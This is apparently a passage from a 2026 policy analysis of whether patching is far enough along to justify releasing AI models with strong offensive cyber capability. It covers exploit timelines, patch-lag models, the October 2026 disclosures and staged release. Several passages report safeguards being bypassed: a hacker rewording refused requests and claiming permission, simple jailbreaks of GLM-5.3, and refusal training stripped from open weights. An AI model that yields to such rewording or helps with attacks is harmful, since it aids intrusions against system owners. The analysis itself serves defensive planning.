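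Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building the exploits themselves. *Aftershock* (2026) reports working exploits for 17 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of Android, and measures how long devices stayed vulnerable. On Google's Pixel phones, eight combinations of flaw and device received a fix, a median of 149.5 days after public disclosure. Another nine still had no fix in the latest release tested, and about half of those had waited at least 94 days. Automatic updates can't deliver a fix until the phone's maker includes it in a release. The phones may have been exposed to attack for less time than these figures suggest, because attackers may not have had exploits on the day of disclosure.

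### What a mean of minus seven days measures

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known figure for how soon attacks follow fixes. This is the mean time to exploit, counted from a patch's release to the first known attack, and it is negative when attacks come before patches on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives means of 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024.

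Fast patching can still prevent attacks when the mean time from fix to first attack is negative, because the mean can combine flaws attacked before their fixes with flaws attacked afterward. Suppose attackers first exploit seven flaws 16 days before their fixes and three flaws 14 days after. The mean is (7 × −16 + 3 × 14) / 10 = −7 days, although none of the attacks began seven days before a fix. Owners could not have patched in time to stop the earliest attacks on the first seven flaws, but they had two weeks to install the fixes for the other three.

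Mandiant found similar proportions in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers used 97 of that year's 138 exploited flaws (70%) as zero-days and the other 41 as n-days. The mean time to exploitation was still five days after the fix, so the mean is a poor guide even to how often attackers strike before a fix exists. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, attackers exploited 12% of the n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Owners therefore had more than a week to patch about 29 of the 41.

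Nobody can repeat this calculation for 2025 from Kutscher's announcement, which gives neither the number of flaws nor their spread around the mean. It cites more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations, but that figure covers the whole report. The mean also excludes flaws with no known attack, which are the great majority.

Better investigation can also lower the mean. In a sample of 100 flaws, the mean would fall by four days if investigators learned that attackers had first used one of them 400 days before its fix rather than on the day of the fix, but no owner would have had less time to patch. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, so the lower mean does not reflect a surge in new zero-days.

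The negative mean shows that patching often comes too late for the first victims. The three flaws that attackers exploited most in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days in business servers that accept connections from the internet. But time to exploit covers only the period up to the first attack, and other attackers often follow. At least two groups exploited one of the three flaws, in Microsoft's SharePoint, before the patch came out, and three more did afterwards. Fast patching could have protected companies from the later attacks.

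### How first attacks are spread over time

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the spread of times, which Kutscher's announcement lacks, but it counts from the publication of a flaw's CVE record instead of the release of the fix. The report covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws between January and June. The table compares them with the 884 from 2025.

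| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The share attacked on or before publication was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the high 2025 figure may have been a temporary rise.

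The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in 2026, mainly because fewer of the exploited flaws were more than a year old. VulnCheck takes the fall as a sign that attackers are getting faster, but the share of these flaws exploited by the end of the first month after publication barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%. Within that share, fewer were exploited before publication and more after it, when an owner can usually do something about them. Half a year of data is too little to tell whether this shift will last.

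Some attacks that came before a flaw's CVE record was published may still have come after its fix. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose fixes are on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers had made 97.1% of the fixes before the CVE record appeared, with a median gap of 18 days. An attacker who struck a week before the record appeared could have learned about the flaw from the fix, and the attack would still fall into VulnCheck's first category.

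Other companies get different figures because they choose different start and end points. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long a serious flaw takes to enter CISA's KEV catalogue. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because a few flaws took far longer than the rest. None of these figures (−7, 5 or 80 days) is a deadline for every patch.

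### AI models and known flaws

In recent laboratory studies, AI agents have cheaply turned many published flaws into working attacks. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a system that divides the work among several agents. According to Shaikh, it installs the original vulnerable program on a test machine and must capture a hidden piece of text to prove that its attack worked. It succeeded with 51% of 841 flaws, at $2.77 per flaw. If that is the average over all attempts, each success cost about $5.40.

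Practical problems caused 360 of about 412 failures. CVE-GENIE could not set up the program in 110 cases, reached its time or cost limit in 198, and hit other technical errors in 52. A patient attacker with a larger budget might therefore succeed more often, but would also have to deal with the victim's own settings and defences, which a fresh test installation lacks.

Success rates differ widely between tests. Shaikh lists a best result of 13% on 40 critical flaws in web applications, 77% on a selected set of JavaScript packages, and 87% on just 15 flaws for agents that received a description of each one. Shaikh's own agents succeeded 67.8% of the time. The tests used different models, flaws and definitions of success, so their results can't be combined into one rate.

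There is less evidence about closed software. *CyberBinGym* (2026) reports that turning a patch for closed software into an exploit has often taken an expert days or weeks. The paper describes the subject as underexplored and introduces a benchmark for it. This gap matters because firewalls and VPN gateways, which attackers often target, mostly run closed software.

Attackers have to adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to each server. In *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the security company Hacktron found that frontier models adapted the exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects this gap to narrow.

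Infosecurity Magazine cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open-weight models are four to seven months behind frontier models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. If this lag also applies to adapting exploits, an open-weight model could do this with PHP2Shell by the spring of 2027, when some servers will almost certainly still lack the fix. Open-weight models may already be able to exploit easier flaws. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software flaws, cites an October 2026 Epoch AI report titled "Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap".

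AI has had less visible effect on real attacks. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 to be the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. VulnCheck found known attacks on 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, about the same rate as for all flaws published in the first half of 2026. Mosk found no measurable rise in the number of exploited flaws at companies with early access to Mythos.

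As far as is publicly known, attackers have not yet used AI agents in large autonomous campaigns. Moody's attributes this to high computing costs and to developers' restrictions on access to the best models. Publishing the weights of a comparable model would remove the restriction on access, so the absence of such campaigns is weak evidence about what would happen after publication.

### October 2026

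The press called a run of critical disclosures in October 2026 "Black October". Hacktron's review provides most of the dates.

| Flaw | Fix published | Earliest dated attack or attempt | Confirmed damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | 17 October | 24 firewalls and a management server taken over |
| Brotli, Google's compression library | 21 October | Reported on 26 October | CISA lists the flaw as exploited, but few details are public |
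| Plex, a home media server | Early August | 17 October | Mining and proxy software installed, number of servers unknown |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | 20 October | None confirmed |
| GitLab, flaw with a score of 10.0 | 21 October | None reported | None reported |

Amazon recorded the first PHP2Shell attempt on its honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attacks, and does not know how the attacker got the details so early. Once the flaw was public, attempts multiplied faster than most administrators could have patched. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands within 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026).

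Most of these attempts probably failed. Wiz had seen no complete, successful attack in its own data. The best-documented damage is to Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run PHP. On 26 October, Dream Research reported that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of 24 of these firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of them belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, says it verified the attackers' tools and the reported results. Check Point, another security company, reported further attacks on organisations in several countries in November, according to CNews.

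Administrators responded faster than usual. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week, leaving about a third. By comparison, Qualys found that 68% of instances were still vulnerable a week after a flaw entered the KEV catalogue. But nearly half of the affected organisations in the Wiz data were still vulnerable after the first week.

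Wiz's figures probably miss most of the cameras and other devices that contain PHP. On 28 October, a week after the fix, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products. It listed 218 as vulnerable, 144 as fixed and 354 as still under investigation, so owners of almost half the products could not tell from the list whether their product was vulnerable.

Software teams use GitLab to store and build their code. Network Security Magazine's *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the flaw GitLab fixed on 21 October affected 12 years of releases. Administrators who had updated on 12 October, when GitLab fixed an earlier flaw, had to update again nine days later.

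Alpine Linux, a volunteer project that makes an operating system, updated its GitLab server twice and remained vulnerable each time. Its staff meant to install the GitLab version with the fix of 12 October but chose the previous one by mistake. Attackers targeted the server on 20 and 21 October. The staff then upgraded again, but the server was still vulnerable because GitLab had put the fix into its own copy of the Ruby programming language, while Alpine used the standard copy. Alpine found no evidence of a break-in but couldn't rule one out, so it rebuilt the server and replaced its passwords and secret keys.

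Counts of exposed GitLab servers differ. Hacktron reports that Shadowserver, an organisation that scans the internet, tracks nearly 2,800 servers running GitLab's Community Edition. CNews, also citing Shadowserver, puts the number of potentially vulnerable servers at more than 10,000, a count that may include other editions. Neither figure shows how many servers have since received the fix.

In October 2021, about six months after GitLab released a fix for an earlier flaw, a scan of 60,000 public GitLab servers found that 50% were still vulnerable and 21% had the update. The scan could not determine the version of the rest. OpenNET's *Захват контроля над уязвимыми серверами GitLab для вовлечения в проведение DDoS-атак* reports that attackers were using vulnerable servers to flood websites with traffic.

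AI's part in the October attacks is mostly presumed. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. The evidence that AI helped discover PHP2Shell is somewhat stronger, because Wiz said that frontier models had made this kind of work easier, but that statement doesn't establish which steps a model carried out. The age of the GitLab flaw is not evidence for or against AI's involvement, because people found decades-old flaws before language models existed.

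None of these sources establishes how many PHP and GitLab servers attackers broke into in total, how many still lacked the fix after the first week, or when the first working exploit existed. The attempt of 17 October doesn't settle the last question, because recorded attempts can fail. When the security company ELLIO replayed a recorded attack on Brotli in its laboratory, the final stage failed all 50 times. A PHP server patched on 28 October had a patch lag of seven days, but its exposure window could therefore have been 11 days, or zero if nobody had adapted an exploit to it by then.

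### Whether secrecy buys time

Of the October cases, Plex best supports withholding details. The company fixed its flaws in early August, a researcher published a full account on 16 October, and a honeypot recorded the first attack a day later. Withholding the account may have delayed attacks by more than two months. But many owners did not install the fix in that time, because Plex mostly runs on home and small-office computers that people often leave alone until something breaks. Attackers may also have exploited the flaws earlier without anyone noticing.

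Mandiant's 2023 analysis found no consistent link between the publication of an exploit and the start of attacks. Attackers quickly used a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plug-in once an exploit was available. They took much longer to use a harder flaw in Fortinet's firewall software, even though exploits for it were public. In these cases, the timing of attacks depended more on how hard the flaw was to exploit than on whether an exploit was public. If AI models can adapt a difficult exploit within hours, system owners can rely less on that difficulty, and the date when details of a flaw are published may matter more.

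Some software makers fix a flaw without announcing it. This hides little in open-source software, because anyone can read the changed code. Maintainers now announce flaws sooner after fixing them, at least in packages used with Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. *X.js* (2026) found that the median gap between fix and announcement fell from 162 days for advisories published up to 2018 to between one and five days for those published since 2023.

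A silent fix can also lengthen the time a system is exposed. Suppose that after an announced fix, attackers build an exploit by day 2 and an owner patches on day 10, leaving the system exposed for 8 days. If the fix is silent, attackers might need until day 12, but an owner who doesn't know the update is urgent might not install it until day 30, leaving the system exposed for 18 days. A browser that updates itself on day 3 in either case would be exposed for one day if the fix were announced and not at all if it were silent. Silent fixes therefore suit products that update themselves but can harm people who have to decide when to patch.

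A coordinated release date gives several companies time to prepare before attackers can read the fix. It works best where one company can update every copy itself. GitLab repaired its own hosted service before it disclosed the October flaw, so customers of that service did not have to install the fix before attackers could exploit the flaw. Central control can work even without advance notice. Google blocked eight weak signing keys in Chrome within two hours of a report about them on 17 October. The keys belonged to eMudhra, a company that issued security certificates for websites, and nobody has confirmed any misuse of them.

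The Brotli fix was harder to coordinate because so many products contain a copy of the library. The library's fix came out on 21 October, Microsoft's fix for its .NET software followed on 25 October, and Amazon planned to finish updating its affected .NET cloud service on 31 October. Attackers could therefore study the public fix for up to ten days while some customers waited for their supplier's update.

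Telling more suppliers in advance would shorten such waits but make a leak more likely. If a maker tells 50 suppliers and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Pentest-Tools.com's account of PHP2Shell describes a leak on a public forum on 20 October, two days before the agreed date. Telling fewer suppliers lowers this risk, but the others can then start work only when attackers do.

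## What a claim of cyber readiness would have to show

A developer who argues that defences are good enough to release a model with strong offensive cyber capability relies on four premises:

1. Defenders have found the important flaws that the model could find.
2. The makers of the software have shipped fixes for those flaws.
3. Owners have installed the fixes, or have adequate controls in their place.
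4. The harm that release would add through the remaining exposed machines is tolerable.

Small shortfalls in the first three add up. Suppose defenders find 90% of the important flaws, makers fix 80% of those, and owners protect 95% of the affected machines. If every flaw affects the same number of machines, together they close only about 68% of the openings an attacker could use (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95). A developer who published only the 95% figure would make the defenses look much stronger than they are.

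### Have defenders found the important flaws?

Nobody can list undiscovered flaws, so the evidence for the first premise has to be indirect. Firefox is a useful case because few programs have been searched so thoroughly. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview.

Researchers at Epoch AI later attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw whose fix was public but not yet shipped with a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla may have introduced the second flaw after the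 search with Mythos, so the search did not necessarily miss it, but Firefox still contained a serious unknown flaw that an open-weight model could find.

The team also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed. This is some evidence that a well-defended program can resist such a model, although the researchers warn that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

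A developer can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two separate searches, a method biologists also use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program, another finds 150, and 100 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the program has about 300. The teams know of 250 between them, so about 50 remain. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, so the second team should use a different model and different methods.

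The search also has to be at least as intensive as an attacker's. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by the research firm Lyptus in which GPT-5.3 Codex, given two million tokens (the units of text a model processes), could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. Given ten million tokens, it could complete half of the tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. A program that withstood a search using two million tokens might therefore fail against an attacker who uses ten million.

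The second premise is easier to check. The record is poor for open-source software, where only 12% of Anthropic's reports had a known patch by November. Even if makers had shipped every fix, the third premise would still depend on whether the fixes had been installed on the affected machines.

### How much exposure would remain

The share of machines still exposed *t* days after a fix ships can be estimated by dividing them into classes and adding up what remains in each:

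E(t) = Σ w · r · [p + (1 − p) · 2^(−t/h)]

For each class, *w* is its share of all machines and *r* is the fraction that an attacker can reach. The part in brackets is the simple survival curve fitted earlier to Qualys's data, where *p* is the share never fixed and *h* is the half-life in days.

The example below is invented, except for the values for manual updates, which come from that fit. It assumes that attackers can reach every machine, so *r* = 1.

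- **Automatic updates:** 80% of machines, of which 1% never get the fix, with a half-life of 7 days for the rest.
- **Manual updates:** 17% of machines, of which 9% never get the fix, with a half-life of 15.5 days for the rest.
- **No fixes:** 3% of machines, all of which stay vulnerable.

| Days after the fix ships | Automatic | Manual | No fixes | Exposed, out of 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
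| 0 | 8,000 | 1,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 14 | 2,060 | 980 | 300 | 3,340 |
| 28 | 575 | 595 | 300 | 1,470 |
| 90 | 81 | 181 | 300 | 562 |
| 365 | 80 | 153 | 300 | 533 |

Exposure falls to 14.7% after four weeks, 5.6% after 90 days and 5.3% after a year. Another 908 machines get the fix between day 28 and day 90. Only 29 more get it over the next nine months, so almost every machine that will ever get the fix has it by day 90.

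The simple curve underestimates how many machines are still exposed in the middle months. Using Qualys's measured 20.6% for the manual class raises the number exposed at day 90 from 562 to about 730, so patching over the next nine months would protect about 200 machines instead of 29. Waiting would help for longer, but exposure would level off at the same number.

After that, the developer or a government has to act rather than wait. If owners disconnected or isolated half of the machines that get no fixes, *r* for that class would fall to 0.5 and 150 fewer machines would be exposed, about five times the reduction from the last nine months of waiting in the table.

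### What a count of machines leaves out

The calculation gives a family's old tablet and a hospital's server equal weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful attack does 1 unit of damage on a machine with automatic updates, 20 on one with manual updates and 5 on one that gets no fixes. After a year, 5.3% of the machines would be exposed, but they would account for 10.7% of the possible damage. Machines with manual updates would account for about two thirds of that damage, although about twice as many of the exposed machines would be ones that get no fixes.

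Even weighting unpatched systems by the damage a compromise would do to their owners is not enough, because attackers can use a few hundred hijacked routers against much more important targets, as Volt Typhoon did.

The table also tracks only one batch of fixes, but researchers and attackers keep finding flaws. Suppose every machine needs a new fix every 30 days. All the machines lack each fix when it ships, and about 13% still lack it 30 days later. Averaged over the month, about 39% of machines lack the newest fix, no matter how long the developer has waited. If a new fix shipped every week, the average would be about 76%.

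These averages depend on how fast owners install fixes. If the half-life for automatic updates were two days instead of seven, the monthly average would fall from 39% to about 21%. It would also fall if makers had found most of the old flaws and so had to ship fixes less often. That is the best reason to expect a delay to help. Devices that receive no fixes would not benefit from faster installation.

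### How far open models are behind

A developer who delays release also has to consider when attackers will get a similar model from someone else. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks such as exploiting a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in its own evaluation. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, however, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

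Later estimates for GLM-5.3 are in much the same range, so it did not clearly narrow the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the figure in its title on Epoch AI's cyber capability index. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US standards institute NIST, which includes CAISI, estimates the gap at about four months.

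On some tasks the gap is much smaller. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after it was announced. In one comparison, according to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

The difference still looks large on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment. The tests were not identical, so the scores give only a rough idea of the gap.

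A lag in months also does not show how quickly the closed models are improving. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 months ahead can manage tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one 7 months ahead about 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so the same lag may now mean a bigger difference in task length.

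Four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days. In the invented example, exposure falls to 5.4% by day 120, so the lag would be long enough for nearly all the patching that will ever happen if every fix shipped on the first day. But finding and repairing the flaws takes up part of that time. Suppose defenders get a model 150 days before attackers get an equivalent one:

- If the maker ships a fix on day 90, owners have 60 days to install it, and 6.6% of machines are still exposed when attackers get their model.
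- If the maker ships it on day 140, owners have 10 days, and about 45% are still exposed.

For machines that update quickly, the date the maker ships the fix matters most. The lag is too short for many other systems, such as the Cisco network equipment in Qualys's sample, plants that stop only once a year, and the unsupported edge devices that US agencies have up to 18 months to remove.

### Comparing harm with release and without it

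Critics can object that nobody could pass a readiness test. Even in the invented example, 533 of every 10,000 machines stay exposed indefinitely. A rule that allowed no exposure would permanently block every capable model, including those that could help defenders, while attackers used whatever was already available.

This is a good objection to requiring zero exposure, but a developer can instead compare the harm expected with release and without it. A simple estimate of the number of extra machines that attackers would take over is

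*N* · *E* · (*a*₁ − *a*₀) · *T*

*N* is the number of machines and *E* is the share of them that is exposed, treated as constant. Each year, attackers take over a fraction *a*₀ of the exposed machines if the model is not released, and *a*₁ if it is. *T* is the number of years until attackers would get an equivalent model anyway.

Suppose there are a million machines, release would raise the fraction of exposed machines that attackers take over each year from 2% to 3%, and an equivalent model is due in six months. If the developer releases when 5.3% of machines are exposed, attackers take over about 265 extra machines. If it releases when 14.7% are exposed, they take over about 735. A full comparison would also subtract the attacks that defenders prevented by using the model. A developer could therefore pass this test with many exposed machines if release added little to what attackers could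 already do.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with safeguards, shows why the comparison with existing models matters. According to the newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, the US government banned the model's export after Amazon reported a way past the safeguards, then lifted the ban in less than three weeks. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its smallest, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The demonstration was therefore poor evidence that Fable 5 had made attackers more capable. It also didn't show that Fable 5 was harmless, since a stronger model may outperform a weaker one only on harder attacks.

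If two companies each expect the other to publish a similar model within a month, each will conclude that its own release adds little harm. Both may then publish, although neither would have done so if it had expected the other to wait. When estimating the harm its release would add, a developer should therefore give much more weight to an equivalent model that outsiders can already download than to one it only expects.

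Whether two models are equivalent also depends on the attack. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos at writing exploits in Anthropic's test, but that doesn't make it equivalent to GPT-6 Astra at breaking into a whole network. The developer would also need to estimate the worst plausible attack as well as the average number of hijacked systems, because hijacking 264 cameras and the control system of a water works could do far more harm than hijacking 265 cameras, even though the count is the same.

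Someone then has to decide how much added harm is tolerable. The developer earns money from release, while much of the damage falls on people who never use the model. That is a reason for someone else to set the limit, before the results are known.

### Release in stages

Staged release is an attractive compromise because defenders get the model first. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* suggests giving a model like Mythos 5 to Glasswing's partners, then to all security teams as they harden key software, and finally to everyone with light safeguards. It argues that by then, even releasing Mythos without safeguards would have been much less risky than in February, and that the risk would keep falling.

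The invented example supports this for the first few months after fixes ship, but not indefinitely. The risk could rise again if makers stopped supporting old products faster than owners replaced them. The stages should therefore depend on measurements of the machines, not on how many months have passed since the model was announced.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a similar rule for open models in general. Developers could publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense because nobody can recall weights once they are published. The paper also calls for public investment in preparedness alongside technical safeguards.

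Z.ai tried a much shorter staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation and that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence.

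Two weeks may be enough to find some faults in a model's safeguards, but it is too short for patching. In the invented example, a third of the machines would still be exposed after 14 days, even if every maker had shipped its fix on the first day. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but Irregular also found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it tested.

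### Lambert's case for open models

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued that people exaggerate the danger of open models. His April 2026 post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, opposed any general halt to them. Lambert guessed that running a model like Mythos would take about 100 high-end processors, costing roughly $10,000 a day, which means far fewer people could run it than download it. He also asked how much defenders could fix with months of private access, and what would never get fixed.

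Those were the right questions, but the cost argument did not last. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos in Anthropic's exploit test with 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of the eight trillion Lambert assumed in his estimate. Ament and colleagues attacked each Firefox version for about a tenth of Lambert's estimated daily cost, although they first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and a realistic test setup.

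In the autumn Lambert went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released as an open model in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden collapse, and pointed out that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after the wave of serious flaws in October. He largely stands by it, though nervously, and concedes that "fine" understates the expensive changes ahead for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He also notes that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

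Lambert is right that some predictions of disaster were too confident, and the absence of a collapse counts against them. But events after August do not show what would have happened in April, because by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had used Mythos for more than four months and makers had shipped many fixes. A month is also a short time to observe the damage, since a break-in may go unnoticed for longer and an abandoned router stays vulnerable for years.

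### Have open models settled the question?

Some security writers think the decision no longer belongs to companies like Anthropic. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (June 2026) argued that governments should spend less effort on restricting models and more on securing government and private systems. He describes a hacker with little apparent skill who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged his requests only ten times, and each time he got past the refusal by rewording the request and stressing that he had permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open model.

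In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals with private copies of such models to manage teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in.

This is persuasive for ordinary hacking, and a developer whose model is no better than existing open ones can reasonably say that release would add little harm. It was too early to say that about the most difficult attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint UK and US test in July on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading US models, with their safeguards switched off, reached the most serious level of exploit on 20 of the flaws. The Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not reach that level on any.

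GLM-5.3 has since narrowed part of that gap, but closed models have also improved. Each new frontier model raises the question again because it can do things that attackers with only open models cannot yet do. Better security for government and private systems would help no matter which model attackers use, so Uren's main recommendation does not depend on settling the debate.

### Safeguards as the condition for release

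In May, Anthropic said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos, and that it would make these models generally available once it had developed such safeguards. This condition differs from a claim of cyber readiness, because Anthropic could meet it without anyone installing another patch.

The approach is reasonable for a model behind an interface. In the estimate of added harm, good safeguards bring *a*₁ closer to *a*₀, so release adds less harm even if many machines are exposed. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against safeguarded Claude models. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a more determined attacker might do better. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai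 found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects.

A company that learns of a jailbreak in its closed model can block it, but it cannot always tell a criminal from a security tester who sends the same request, as the hacker in Uren's account showed. AISI notes that anyone with an open model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to base its case for readiness mainly on the state of the machines and on what attackers can already do.

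### Why defenders want open models

Restricting models also hinders defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face did so because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

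Security companies also object to relying on closed models. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, written for Hacktron, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini warn that a government may restrict the export of these models or a developer may quietly weaken them for security work. An open model lets a hospital or bank examine its own systems without sending data to another company, and no provider can withdraw it during an emergency.

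A comparison of harm should count these benefits. They are greatest for defenders who can act on what the model finds. A software company can repair its own code, and Hugging Face could defend its own servers. A hospital that uses a model to find a flaw in a sealed scanner still has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, and a household is unlikely to run the model at all.

The Hugging Face case also doesn't show that every new model needs to be open, since GLM-5.2 was useful despite being well behind the best closed models. Vetted access could give defenders a stronger model without giving it to everyone, and Anthropic already exempts some verified security professionals from certain safeguards. But such a programme would have to admit small hospitals, volunteer maintainers and foreign companies quickly, including during an attack, and the argument for open models becomes stronger if it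 can't.

### What a credible claim would publish

The table lists what a developer could publish to support a restricted release, and what it would have to add for open weights.

| Subject | For a restricted release | Also needed for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Results with safeguards off and a large budget, compared with the best model attackers already have | Results after independent testers have removed refusals and trained the model further for attacks |
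| Flaws found | Which programs defenders searched, and what a second search with a different model found | Searches of old versions and embedded devices that people still use |
| Fixes shipped | Dates and outcomes for all reports, including those still open | A plan for serious flaws that will never get a fix |
| Fixes installed | Survival curves for each class of machine, counted from the day the fix shipped and including unfixed machines | Estimates for machines that no inventory or scanner covers, including those past end of life |
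| Controls | Recent independent tests of the barriers that protect unpatched machines | The same tests by people using the model without safeguards |
| Remaining harm | Average and worst plausible harm, with release and without it | The same estimates for as long as the exposed devices stay in use |
| After release | What would make the developer tighten access, and who decides | Independent approval before publication |

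The developer can publish most of this without revealing unfixed flaws. It could publish totals, release hashes of the individual reports as Anthropic does, and let an outside auditor examine the reports.

Evidence about installed fixes is the hardest to obtain, because the developer owns few of the machines. Makers whose products update automatically often know how many copies run each version. Scanner companies have data on corporate systems, and internet providers know which routers they supplied. A government could ask all of them for figures that use the same format and starting date and include unfixed machines.

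A random sample can show that exposure is low, but not that it is zero. If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen machines and find none exposed, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. Among a million machines, nearly 10,000 could still be exposed. That might be acceptable if the flaw reveals the contents of a printer's memory, but it would be poor evidence of safety if attackers need only a few hundred routers to build a botnet. Inspectors also can't sample machines that nobody has listed, so they would have to search for those separately.

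Anthropic's dashboard and Qualys's survival curves already provide parts of this evidence. To support a release, the developer would have to connect the two by tracking each flaw its model can exploit, from the first report to the machines that run the affected software.
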